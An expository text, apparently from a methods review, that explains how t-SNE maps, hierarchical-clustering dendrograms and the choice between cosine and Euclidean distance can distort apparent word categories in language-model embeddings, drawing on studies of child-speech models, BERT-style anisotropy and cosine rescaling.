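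### When all distances are nearly equal

Points that are all the same distance apart have no clusters for t-SNE to display. Li and Mossel proved that the best possible map of four or more such points puts them all on the same spot, because that is the only way to make their similarities on the plane equal, as they are in the data. The same happens with any data if the user sets the perplexity to n − 1 or more, since every word then counts equally as a neighbour.

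Bergam and colleagues proved that every map t-SNE can produce for a given number of points can also come from points whose distances are almost exactly equal. To demonstrate this, they started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by no more than 1%. The maps looked strikingly different depending on which distances they changed.

They chose these changes deliberately, but chance can also produce small differences. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly equidistant, so the map of an untrained network's word embeddings depends on accidental differences in distance. Li and Mossel proved that the best map of many random points on a high-dimensional sphere is a tiny clump, but only if the bell curves have a fixed width. With a perplexity setting, the algorithm narrows the curves until the accidental differences affect the map.

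### One point that hides two clusters

Bergam and colleagues also found that adding one point can make real clusters disappear from the map. They drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the two clusters clearly. When they added a point at the average of the others, the clusters were no longer visible. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points. Adding the point hardly changed a PCA plot.

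The average has this effect because it is usually closer to the other points than they are to one another. If 400 points are all at a distance of 1 from one another, their average is only 0.71 away from each of them. The added point is therefore the nearest neighbour of most of the others and takes up a large share of their neighbour probability, which leaves less for the members of each cluster. As a result, the map keeps the points close to the added point instead of to one another. The effect is strongest at low perplexities. At a perplexity of 1, all of a point's neighbour probability goes to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues proved that in this case a dataset with a silhouette score of 0 and one with a score of 0.42 can have identical maps once the point is added.

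The researchers tried a similar attack on language data, using 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics: business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology. The language model RoBERTa had converted each article into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The researchers made new points to connect articles on different topics, averaging 10 random articles with the centre of a large cluster to make each one. Adding 220 of these points, equal to about 10% of the number of articles, halved the map's silhouette score for the five topics. Adding 1,100 points far from all the articles did not weaken the clusters on the map.

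These vectors represent whole articles, and the researchers designed the added points to distort the map. On a map of words, the closest natural equivalent would be a word whose vector happened to lie near the average of all the others. Removing one word at a time and redrawing the map each time would show whether any single word has this much influence.

### Whether a map of 48 words could be an impostor

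Any n points fit into n − 1 dimensions, and adding a constant to all the squared distances between them never requires more. For 48 words, 47 dimensions are enough. The embeddings by Wang and colleagues have 512, so the same space could hold a set of vectors that gives the same 48-word map but has almost no separation between nouns and verbs.

The construction also works for the cosine distance they used. If all the pairwise cosines are close enough to 0, there are always 48 vectors that have them.

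An exact impostor for a map of 2,000 words may need up to 1,999 dimensions, so it might not fit into 512. This makes the whole-vocabulary maps by Qin and colleagues somewhat harder to imitate exactly, but it doesn't show how strong the clusters are, because the theorem by Arora and colleagues covers large datasets with very weak separation.

None of this suggests that the child-speech vectors are impostors, only that the map can't rule it out.

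### Why the same property can be useful

t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which helps when the constant comes from noise. If each of d coordinates contains independent random noise with standard deviation s, the squared distance between any two points rises by about 2ds². With many dimensions, the increase is almost the same for every pair, so t-SNE largely cancels it.

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this defence and illustrate it with two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances between points became more nearly equal, but the map still showed two clusters. Anyone who wants to know whether the data come from two sources would prefer this map to one that faithfully shows the distances becoming equal.

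Word embeddings may contain information that the network uses but that affects t-SNE as noise would. The vector for *kitty* has to help predict both what *kitty* shares with *doggy* and what distinguishes the two. If every word has a similar amount of this individual content, pointing in its own direction, it adds about the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE then removes much of it and displays what groups of words share. This helps to show whether the vectors contain any trace of word classes, but it is misleading about whether word classes are the main way the network organises its vocabulary, because the map hides how much else the vectors contain.

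Researchers often reduce the dimensions of the vectors with PCA before they run t-SNE. This breaks the exact invariance, so an impostor may no longer give exactly the same map as the original. But in a test on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues applied PCA first and could still make datasets with similar maps and very different silhouette scores.

### Clusters and neighbours that the map misses

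t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that do exist. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, collected well-clustered real datasets that t-SNE did not represent faithfully even after reasonable tuning. According to Bergam and colleagues, these datasets don't meet the separation conditions that Arora and colleagues assumed, so the examples don't contradict the theorem. They do suggest that its conditions are stricter than what people would ordinarily call well clustered. If two kinds of verb overlap on a map, therefore, the vectors may still distinguish them.

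t-SNE can also hide the fact that an item is an outlier. Bergam and colleagues mapped 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. The frauds were outliers in the original data and mostly stayed apart on a PCA plot, but t-SNE mixed them with the other transactions. In the researchers' other tests, t-SNE often placed outliers at the edge of a cluster. A word that fits none of the categories on a map may likewise appear to belong to one of them.

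Some loss is unavoidable with any method. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (2025), Snoeck, Bergam and Verma considered every possible pattern of neighbours among n points. They proved that, for nearly all of these patterns, keeping all neighbours close together and everything else further away takes a number of dimensions that grows with n. They also cite a 1989 result by Reiterman and colleagues, who found that with 37 or more points, nearly all patterns need at least n/15 dimensions for a fixed distance to separate neighbours from non-neighbours exactly. For 48 points, n/15 is 3.2, so even a three-dimensional plot would be too small for nearly all patterns.

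This applies to patterns picked at random, and the neighbours of real words are far from random. If all nouns were neighbours of one another and of no verbs, and vice versa, a single line would be enough to show these relations. But Snoeck and colleagues found that the number of dimensions typically still has to grow when the data have obvious clusters, because the neighbour relations inside and between the clusters are too complicated.

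Their result is compatible with the guarantee by Arora and colleagues, which concerns whole clusters rather than individual neighbours. A map can separate nouns from verbs correctly and still get many of the neighbours within each group wrong, much as the maps of cells did with cell types. A map is therefore better evidence that nouns and verbs form separate groups than that *milk* and *cow* are close.

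### Comparison with PCA and multidimensional scaling

Researchers often choose t-SNE because other methods produce maps that look blurred. Yang and Baayen (2025), in *Comparing the semantic structures of lexicon of Mandarin and English*, compared three methods on 2,173 Mandarin and 2,150 English words from 21 categories, including animals, food, body parts and verbs of motion. They used vectors of 300 numbers from FastText, a relative of word2vec trained on web pages and Wikipedia. In both languages, t-SNE gave the clearest groups. PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS) also separated most nouns from verbs and adjectives, but the finer categories overlapped much more.

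A separate test by Yang and Baayen helps show whether the clearer groups are also more accurate. They trained classifiers to recognise a word's category from its full vector and tested them on words left out of the training. The best classifier for Mandarin was right 92% of the time, and the best for English 88%. Always guessing the largest Mandarin category would be right only 18% of the time. The categories are therefore largely distinguishable in 300 dimensions, and much of the overlap on the PCA and MDS plots comes from flattening the data.

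Li and Mossel show the same thing with artificial data. They made ten clusters of 100 points each, with equidistant centres. PCA performed much worse than t-SNE, so in this case t-SNE's clearer map was also more accurate.

The five categories of Mandarin verb don't form separate groups on the t-SNE map. Yang and Baayen suggest that verbs tend to have more meanings than concrete nouns. Despite the overlap on the map, the classifier recognised the verb categories 79% of the time on average, compared with 95% for the noun categories. The verb categories are harder to tell apart, as they appear to be on the map, but they are much more distinct than they look there.

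For the Mandarin vectors, the first dimension of MDS and the second of PCA also showed a difference unrelated to the 21 categories. They separated words written with simplified characters from words whose characters had never been simplified. FastText was trained on texts in both simplified and traditional Chinese, so the two kinds of word had occurred in different contexts. Yang and Baayen left these dimensions out of their plots because they were interested in meaning, but the finding is important for anyone who wants to know what the vectors mainly encode. A t-SNE map has no axis that corresponds to such a difference, so a reader who sees only clear semantic groups could easily miss it.

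Yang and Baayen think another advantage of the blurred plots is that they show how fuzzy categories are. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued in the 1970s that some members of a category are more typical than others and that the boundaries are often vague. A t-SNE map can make such a category look compact and sharply bounded. But the blur on a PCA plot doesn't measure fuzziness either, since PCA can make distinct groups overlap. To find out whether *chicken* is a borderline case between animals and food, a researcher would have to compare its distances to the two groups in all 300 dimensions.

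## How a dendrogram is built and how it misleads

A dendrogram gives a distance for every join between groups of words, whereas a t-SNE map doesn't show how far apart two groups are. The dendrogram's distances depend on the clustering method as well as on the word vectors, and the method produces a complete tree even when the words form no groups.

### Merging words into a tree

The usual method is *agglomerative clustering*, which starts with each word in its own group. The algorithm finds the two closest groups, merges them and draws a join at a height equal to the distance between them. (Many trees are drawn sideways, so "height" may run from left to right.) It then calculates the new group's distance from each of the others and repeats these steps until only one group remains. A tree of 48 words therefore has 47 joins. The algorithm never undoes a merger, even if later ones make it look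 like a mistake.

For groups of more than one word, the algorithm needs a linkage rule. Gagolewski, Cena and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Clustering with OWA-based Linkages, the Lance–Williams Formula, and Dendrogram Inversions*, give formulas for the common ones. If group U contains m words and group V contains n words, four of these rules are:

- Single linkage: d(U, V) = the smallest |u − v|
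- Complete linkage: d(U, V) = the largest |u − v|
- Average linkage: d(U, V) = Σ |u − v| / (m n)
- Ward linkage: d(U, V) = [m n / (m + n)] |ū − v̄|²

Here |u − v| is the distance between a word in U and a word in V, the sum runs over all such pairs, and ū and v̄ are the average vectors of the two groups. Ward's formula gives the amount by which a merger increases the total squared distance between words and the centre of their group. (Gagolewski and colleagues use twice this amount, which leaves the order of the joins unchanged.)

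*Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) puts the number of such rules at about 20. Some of them can produce *inversions*, where a later join is lower than an earlier one. Centroid linkage, for example, uses the distance between the centres of two groups. If three words are all 1 apart, two of them merge at a height of 1, but the third is only 0.87 from their midpoint, so it joins at 0.87. The four rules above never produce inversions.

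### Five points without groups

Take five points on a line, at 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6. The gaps between them grow slowly from 1 to 1.3, so there is no obvious place to divide them. All four rules still return a tree, with joins at these heights:

| Join | Single | Complete | Average | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Third | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.41 |
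| Fourth | 1.3 | 4.6 | 2.83 | 9.63 |

Single linkage adds the points one by one, from left to right. The other three rules make two groups, {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3, 4.6}, and join them last. In Ward's tree the last join is four times as high as the one before it, which looks like strong evidence of two groups.

With complete linkage, the last join is always at the largest distance between any two points in the data, which here is the 4.6 between the two ends. A long branch at the top of such a tree therefore doesn't show that the data fall into two groups.

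The point at 2.1 is also grouped questionably. It is closer to 1 than to 3.3, and its mean distance from {0, 1} is 1.6, compared with 1.85 from the other members of its group. But 0 and 1 merged first, and under complete linkage the distance from 2.1 to that pair is its distance to 0, the farther point, so 3.3 counts as closer. If the point were at 1.9, it would merge with 1 at the first step, and the two groups would be {0, 1, 1.9} and {3.3, 4.6}.

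The choice of linkage rule also matters when the data contain real groups. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 30 points in three equally distant groups. Single linkage found the true groups much less often than average or complete linkage did. According to *An Overview of Statistical Data Analysis* (2019), no method is best, and some authors advise using several.

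### The order of the leaves

Two words next to each other at the edge of a tree can be dissimilar, though readers naturally assume they are similar. The two sides of each of the 47 joins can be swapped, so the same tree can be drawn with its 48 words in 2⁴⁷ different orders, or about 141 trillion. For example, the complete-linkage tree of the five points can have its leaves in the order 0, 1, 4.6, 2.1, 3.3, which puts 1 next to 4.6 although they are 3.6 apart.

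To compare two words, a reader has to find the lowest join that connects them and check its height. In the reordered tree, 1 and 4.6 meet at the last join, at a height of 4.6. This height is not the distance between the two words. Under complete linkage, 1 and 2.1 also meet at 4.6, although they are only 1.1 apart.

A dendrogram shows distances as the heights of its joins, so unlike a t-SNE map, it can distinguish the original dataset, with distances of 1 and 2, from the earlier impostor dataset, with distances of 10.05 and 10.20. But if the printed scale starts at 10 instead of 0, the impostor's top join will look four times as high as the others.

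If 48 untrained word embeddings are random vectors with 512 dimensions, the distance 1 − cos(u, v) ranges from roughly 0.86 for the closest pair to 1.14 for the furthest. Complete linkage would put all 47 joins between these values, and a tree scaled so that this narrow range fills the page could appear to have plenty of structure.

### Cutting the tree

A tree becomes a set of categories only when someone cuts it at a chosen height and counts each separate branch as a group. The complete-linkage tree of the five points gives two groups when cut at a height of 3, three groups at 2, and four groups at 1.1. The 37 clusters that Redington and colleagues found among 1,000 words likewise depended on where they cut their tree.

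A common rule of thumb is to cut the tree where the heights of successive joins differ most. In the five-point tree, the largest difference is between 2.5 and 4.6, so the rule gives two groups even though the data have no clear ones. Researchers who label branches by eye have even more freedom, because they can cut at one height among the nouns and at another among the verbs.

### Two pictures of the same CBOW vectors

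Wang and colleagues printed both a t-SNE map and a tree of the CBOW embeddings, using cosine for each. Their caption describes the nouns and verbs as two large clusters. Readers can easily overlook a stray word or two on a map. The tree allows a stricter check, because the words in a branch always form an unbroken run of leaves, however the tree is drawn, so a category interrupted by other words is not a branch.

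Because *work* lies among the nouns, the verbs do not form a branch of their own. This placement may be correct, since *work* is also a noun and the parents may have used it as one. Its position between *bread* and *book* doesn't show that it is especially similar to either. It could be unlike all the other words and have joined the nouns late.

The same check works for the tree of 48 nouns in eight semantic categories. The table shows the number of leaves from the first member of each category to the last, including both. Since each category has six words, a category that formed its own branch would score 6, and six words in random positions would score about 36 on average. The LSTM's order comes from the preprint by Wang and colleagues.

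| Category | LSTM | CBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 6 | 6 |
| Clothing | 6 | 37 |
| Vehicles | 10 | 40 |
| Animals | 11 | 24 |
| Places | 12 | 16 |
| Household objects | 14 | 20 |
| Food and drink | 18 | 36 |
| Toys | 35 | 27 |

In the CBOW tree, any branch that contains all six animals must also contain at least 18 other words. Only the body parts form an unbroken run. The LSTM's categories are more compact, except for toys. But a single stray word can change these numbers a great deal. For example, five of CBOW's clothing words are side by side, and only *sock* is far away.

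CBOW's tree may also reflect grammatical number more than meaning. Of its first 12 leaves, 11 are plurals, such as *cars* and *blocks*, or words like *milk* that have no ordinary plural, and they come from four different categories. This interpretation depends on most of them sharing a branch, but it would fit CBOW's narrow window.

Wang and colleagues say their trees measure similarity by cos(u, v), but they don't name the linkage rule, and neither does Elman where he describes his tree. Without knowing the linkage rule, readers can't rebuild the trees from the vectors or tell whether the animals are scattered because of the embeddings or because of the rule.

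### Checking how well the tree fits

The *cophenetic correlation*, which the biologists Robert Sokal and F. James Rohlf proposed in 1962, measures how well a tree represents the original distances. It is the correlation, across all pairs of words, between the original distance between two words and the height of the lowest join that connects them in the tree. A value of 1 means that the heights follow the distances perfectly.

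For the five points, the correlation is 0.59 with single linkage and 0.61 with both complete and average linkage. It therefore gives little help in choosing between the single-linkage tree, which is a chain, and the other two, which each have two groups.

A high value doesn't show that the groups are far apart either. The correlation is exactly 1 when all distances within the groups are 1 and all distances between them are 2, and also when those distances are 10.05 and 10.20. A low value is more useful, because it means readers should not rely on the heights in the tree.

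### Checking whether branches come back

*Bootstrap support* measures how often a branch reappears when the data change slightly. Ryota Suzuki and Hidetoshi Shimodaira released a widely used program for this, pvclust, in 2006. For word vectors, its input would be a table with a column for each of the 512 dimensions. The program draws columns at random, with repeats, and builds a new tree from them. After many rounds, the support for a branch is the share of trees that have a branch with exactly the same words. The program also reports a bias-corrected version of this figure.

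Low support means that a group depends on small accidents, as the groups in the five-point example do. If a branch has high support, it doesn't depend on a few dimensions, but its words may still not form a category. For example, *milk*, *farm* and *cow* might stay together in every round because they appear together in one picture book.

The 512 dimensions also come from a single training run, so resampling them cannot show whether the network would form the same branch if trained again. Wang and colleagues trained each network three times from different random starting values. Comparing the trees from the three runs would test this.

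A different approach, published by Patrick Kimes and colleagues in 2017, tests whether a branch needs two groups to explain it. The test works down from the top of the tree and checks at each join whether a single Gaussian cloud could have produced the same degree of separation. Even if the test rules out a single Gaussian cloud, the data may not have separate groups, because it can differ from such a cloud in other ways.

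### Testing groups that came from the same data

Suppose a researcher notices two branches and tests whether their average vectors differ. An ordinary significance test assumes that the researcher chose the groups before seeing the data. Clustering puts nearby points together, so the averages of the resulting groups will differ even if the data contain no real groups. In simulations in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026), an ordinary test gave a false positive in 85% to 100% of cases.

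Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues clustered one half of a simulated dataset and assigned each point in the other half to the nearest cluster. The ordinary test still gave far too many false positives on the second half, because it was run on the same data used to assign those points to clusters.

Gao and colleagues' test considers only datasets in which the algorithm would find the same two groups. Among these, it calculates how often the groups' averages would be at least as far apart as in the real data if the true averages were equal. To do this, they move the two groups towards or away from each other, keep everything else fixed, and work out at which distances the algorithm still finds the same groups.

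In the five-point example, the averages of {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3, 4.6} are 2.83 apart. Suppose the points contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the groups had been chosen in advance, noise alone would produce a difference at least this large with probability 0.04, which many researchers would call significant. But the algorithm would not have found these groups if they were even 0.1 closer together. The difference should therefore be compared only with differences of at least 2.73. Among those, the probability of 2.83 or more is 0.84, so the difference is no longer evidence for two groups.

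Gao and colleagues also tried the corrected test on real cells, clustering 600 immune cells of a single type into three groups with Ward linkage. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of groups, while the corrected test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. For a mixture of three known cell types, the corrected p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷, so the corrected test can detect real differences.

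The test can also miss real differences. Among 107 penguins, it correctly found no significant difference between two clusters of the same species, but it also gave p-values from 0.07 to 0.71 for three pairs of clusters from different species. The test had little power for these pairs because, although the clusters looked well separated, the algorithm would have stopped finding them if they had been slightly closer together. A large p-value therefore doesn't show that two branches are the same.

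The test would be difficult to apply to word vectors. It assumes independent items with Gaussian noise, but a network learns all its word vectors together. It also requires a distance that depends only on the difference between two vectors, which rules out cosine distance. The original version can be used only if we know how the noise in different dimensions varies together. Chen and Gao removed that requirement, but their method needs more items in the two groups than there are dimensions, so 512-dimensional vectors would need at least 513 words.

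The correction is necessary only when the groups come from the tree. Grammar defines nouns and verbs independently of the vectors, so a researcher can compare them without correcting for the clustering. A branch that someone notices first and names afterwards, such as "farm words", needs either the correction or new data.

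## How the choice of distance changes the clusters

Because Euclidean distance and cosine can give a word different neighbours, the choice between them can also change which categories a dendrogram or a t-SNE map appears to show. Suppose a network's embeddings had only two dimensions, and three words had these vectors:

dog = (2, 1), cat = (8, 4), run = (2, −0.5)

By Euclidean distance, *dog* is 1.5 from *run* and 6.7 from *cat*. The cosine similarity between *dog* and *cat* is 1.0, because the vector for *cat* is exactly four times the vector for *dog*, while the similarity between *dog* and *run* is 0.76. A tree would therefore join *dog* to *run* first using Euclidean distance but to *cat* first using cosine, so a researcher could conclude from the same three vectors that the network separates animals from actions or that it doesn't.

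### Vectors of length 1

The two measures disagree here because the vector for *cat* is much longer than the other two. If the researcher first divides each vector by its length, the disagreement disappears. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2 u · v = 2 [1 − cos(u, v)]

A higher cosine therefore always means a smaller Euclidean distance, so every word has the same neighbours in the same order by both measures. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) derives this equation as part of a reply to critics of cosine. In the example, *dog* and *cat* are at the same point, and *run* is 0.69 away from both.

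Single and complete linkage use only the order of the distances, so they would build trees with the same branches from either measure. But the heights of the joins would change, and so would the silhouette score. If all the nouns are at a cosine distance of 0.70 from one another and 0.90 from the verbs, the nouns' score is 0.22. The corresponding Euclidean distances are 1.18 and 1.34, which give a score of 0.12. Researchers can't compare silhouette scores from two papers without knowing which distance each paper used.

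### What the length of a vector carries

Cosine ignores vector length, which helps only if length is irrelevant to the question. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025), a review of how people use cosine, identifies embeddings whose length carries meaning as a main case where cosine fails.

The main concern for word categories is that an embedding's length may reflect the word's frequency. Training moves a frequent word's embedding towards a hidden state more often than it moves a rare word's, so the frequent word's vector can grow longer while the rare word's stays closer to its random starting values. But a very frequent word occurs in so many contexts that these steps may partly cancel out.

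Suppose that the verbs on a plot are frequent and have vectors of length 3, the nouns are rarer and have vectors of length 1, and all the vectors are at right angles to one another. The vectors contain no information about which words are alike. But by Euclidean distance, two nouns are 1.41 apart, a noun and a verb are 3.16 apart, and two verbs are 4.24 apart. A dendrogram would join all the nouns into one branch before adding any verb. This branch would look like a learned category, although it reflects only that the nouns are rarer. By cosine distance, all the words are equally far apart, so no branch stands out.

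Cosine distance doesn't completely remove the effect of word frequency, because frequency also affects a vector's direction. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) found that in several widely used sets of word embeddings, including word2vec and GloVe, a word's position along the two directions of greatest variation reflects its frequency to a significant degree.

Even a moderate effect of word frequency can produce clusters. Suppose each word has a component of length 1 in its own direction, plus a component in a shared direction that is 0.5 for frequent words and −0.5 for rare ones. The cosine is then 0.2 between two frequent words or two rare words, and −0.2 between a frequent word and a rare one. The silhouette score for "frequent" against "rare" is 0.33, higher than in the example with nouns and verbs. If most of the frequent words on a plot are verbs, a reader could easily mistake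 this difference in frequency for a difference in part of speech.

Frequency also affects comparisons between hidden states. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) reports that cosine between BERT's hidden states underestimates how similar people judge frequent words to be. In one analysis of 2,710 comparisons between two uses of a word with the same meaning, the cosine fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled, after allowing for its number of senses and whether it was a noun. At that rate, a word 1,000 times as frequent as another would have cosines about 0.1 lower. On a map, frequent words would look more scattered than their meanings justify.

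### Vectors crowded in one direction

If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would have an average cosine of 0. When the average is well above 0, researchers call the vectors *anisotropic*. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found anisotropic vectors in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 except the input layer. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

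Word embeddings have a milder form of the problem. Mu and Viswanath found that all the word vectors in a set share a common vector, the average over the vocabulary. In word2vec, this average has a length of 0.69, while a typical word vector has a length of 2.04. If all the vectors were equally long, the average cosine between two words would be (0.69 / 2.04)², or about 0.11.

A high average cosine doesn't necessarily change the clusters. Suppose every vector consists of a shared part of length m and the word's own part of length s, at right angles to each other. If the own parts of two words are a and b, then

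1 − cos(u, v) = [s² / (m² + s²)] × [1 − cos(a, b)]

The component that all the word vectors share shrinks every cosine distance by the same factor. This changes the scale of a dendrogram but not the nearest neighbours, the silhouette score or the possible t-SNE maps.

Cosine similarity becomes misleading when the words' own parts differ in length. If the shared part has length 1, two unrelated words whose own parts have length 0.5 have a cosine of 0.8, while two whose own parts have length 2 have a cosine of only 0.2. The first pair would look like close neighbours only because their vectors contain so little besides the shared part.

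### Subtracting the average

A researcher can remove the shared part by subtracting the average vector from every word vector, which is called *centring*. This leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change the cosines considerably. Mu and Viswanath also removed the directions of greatest variation, three for word2vec and two for GloVe. They suggest removing about one direction for every 100 dimensions.

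They tested whether this helped an algorithm sort words into categories such as animals. The table shows the percentage of words the algorithm placed correctly in three standard test sets.

| Test set | word2vec, original | word2vec, processed | GloVe, original | GloVe, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 54.4 | 57.7 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| ESSLLI | 75.0 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Battig | 72.0 | 81.7 | 86.6 | 86.6 |

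For word2vec, the processing improved the results by up to ten percentage points without further training, so the information about categories must already have been in the vectors, partly hidden by the shared directions. But if a researcher tries several kinds of processing and publishes the version with the clearest groups, that clarity is weaker evidence, because the researcher selected for it.

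The result also depends on which words are averaged. The average of *dog*, *cat* and *run* is (4, 1.5). After subtracting it, the cosine between *dog* and *cat* falls from 1.0 to −0.95, and the cosine between *dog* and *run* rises from 0.76 to 0.86. This happens because the vector for *cat* is long and shifts the average towards *cat*, leaving *dog* and *run* on the other side of it. For a plot of 48 words, it is therefore safer to average over the network's whole vocabulary than over the plotted words alone.

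### A few dimensions that outweigh the rest

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the crowding of word vectors in transformers to a few dimensions. Cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, so they calculated how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine between random words. They studied BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose vectors all have 768 dimensions. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average cosine.

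In XLNet's last layer, the largest dimension averages 180, while the others average close to 0 and have a standard deviation of 0.77. If that dimension were 180 for every word, two otherwise unrelated words would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

A dimension with the same large value for every word would do little harm, since it would act like the shared part in the formula above. To test whether the dominant dimensions also determine which words look similar, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest one and recalculated the cosines for 500,000 pairs of words. In XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained less than 3% of the variation in the old ones, so nearly all the differences between pairs had come from one of the 768 dimensions.

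Word embeddings were much less affected. After the same removal, the new cosines explained 99.8% of the variation for word2vec, 98.7% for GloVe, and 99.9% for the input embeddings of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, but only 81% for those of RoBERTa. This is reassuring for the maps by Wang and colleagues and Qin and colleagues, which show word embeddings. But two of the six networks that Qin and colleagues trained were modelled on RoBERTa, so those are worth checking for dominant dimensions.

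The dominant dimensions of hidden states can create misleading clusters. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these dimensions correlate strongly with a word's position in the text and with punctuation, so a cluster may contain words from similar positions instead of words of a similar kind. They also set each dimension to zero in turn, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and found that the dimensions that dominated the cosine did not dominate the predictions to the same extent. Switching to Euclidean distance doesn't help, because the same dimensions dominate it too.

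To fix this, they *standardise* the vectors by subtracting the average in each dimension and dividing by the standard deviation, so that all the dimensions vary equally. Afterwards, the cosines matched people's judgements of word similarity better, and the later layers no longer seemed worse than the earlier ones.

### Evidence from newer models

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares 19 similarity measures on 19 models with up to seven billion parameters, including versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and Pythia. The tests used pairs of sentences that people had rated or labelled, so they concern sentence vectors rather than word vectors.

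Parupudi counted a model as crowded if one dimension held more than 1% of the total variance. On the ten models below this limit, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the human labels by only 0.001 on average. On the nine crowded models, it improved the correlation by 0.055, from a low 0.324. The best alternatives limit the influence of very large values. One compares the ranks of the numbers in two vectors instead of their sizes, much as Redington and colleagues did with word counts.

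Parupudi removed the ten directions of greatest variation from each model to test whether the crowded directions were responsible. On the crowded models, the correlation for cosine rose to 0.417, and the other measures' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. On the other models, removing the top ten directions made cosine slightly worse because those directions contained useful information, so researchers should check for crowding before applying this correction.

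Most of the crowded models were ordinary language models, while most models trained to compare texts by cosine were well spread. Both groups had exceptions, so the type of training does not reliably predict whether a model is crowded. Replacing cosine with Euclidean distance made little difference, lowering the correlation by 0.0002 on the well-spread models and 0.006 on the crowded ones. In these models, unlike in the example of *dog*, *cat* and *run*, a few dominant dimensions were a bigger problem than differences in vector length.

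### When training does not fix the angles

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argue in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that the cosines between embeddings are arbitrary in some models, because training determines the predictions but not the scale of each dimension.

A network's predictions depend on its embeddings only through the scores h · e(w), plus a constant for each word. If we multiply the second number in every embedding by 10 and divide the second number in every hidden state by 10, the scores stay the same. But *dog* becomes (2, 10) and *run* becomes (2, −5), so their cosine falls from 0.76 to −0.84. If we rescale the first number in the same way instead, their cosine rises to nearly 1. The cosine between *dog* and *cat* stays at 1 in both cases because their vectors point in the same direction.

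Steck and colleagues studied simple linear models of the kind that recommend films or products, which learn two sets of vectors. They proved that, with one common training objective, rescaling the dimensions of one set and applying the inverse to the other fits the data equally well but can change the cosines. In a special case, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different products exactly 0. Another common objective penalises large values in each set separately, which leaves only one possible value for each cosine. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity.

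"Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?" simulates 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 products that belong to five known groups. Three rescalings of the same trained model gave the same predictions but very different pictures of the groups. The paper suggests training the model with cosine similarity from the start, or comparing its predictions, which rescaling doesn't change, instead of its embeddings.

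Bouhsine accepts the result but attributes it to the training rather than to cosine. If every embedding must have length 1 during training, the model can't rescale the embeddings, because that would change their lengths. Dividing the vectors by their lengths after training doesn't help, because their directions already depend on whichever scaling training produced.

The proof has a gap, because rescaling vectors can change their cosine while leaving their lengths at 1. For example, the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first numbers by 1.22 and their second numbers by 0.71 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine to 0.5. In a large vocabulary whose vectors point in many directions, rescaling is very unlikely to keep every vector at length 1, so the conclusion should hold in practice. The two sides also disagree less than their papers'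 titles suggest, since Steck and colleagues themselves say that cosine is not the underlying cause.

Among the child-speech networks, a CBOW model with separate input and output vectors has exactly the freedom this objection depends on, because it only averages the input vectors and multiplies the result by the output vectors. The LSTM by Wang and colleagues has less freedom, since it uses the same embeddings for input and output and its hidden values must lie between −1 and 1. Qin and colleagues trained their networks with weight decay and dropout, two common safeguards against overfitting. In the linear models, the equivalent of weight decay fixes the cosines, but the equivalent of dropout doesn't. Steck and colleagues expect such combinations to make cosines in deep networks harder to interpret, but they did not test this.

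The objection is weakest for words that occur in nearly the same contexts. If training gives them vectors with the same direction, as it did for *dog* and *cat* in the example, no rescaling can separate them. The objection is stronger for looser groups such as "animate nouns", whose members have similar values on some dimensions and different values on others.

### What t-SNE programs do with cosine distances

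Wang and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both used t-SNE with the distance 1 − cos(u, v). The t-SNE formula squares the distances, and the common programs do this whichever distance the user chooses. According to the scikit-learn 1.1 documentation, the program has always squared them since that version. The code for version 1.7.2, in Debian's *_t_sne.py*, still does so and includes the developers' comment "Not sure of the implication of using a different metric."

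The R package Rtsne also squares any distances the user supplies, according to the formula in Krijthe's (2023) *T-Distributed Stochastic Neighbor Embedding using a Barnes-Hut Implementation*. NVIDIA's program squares them by default, but its documentation advises users to turn this off for distances other than Euclidean.

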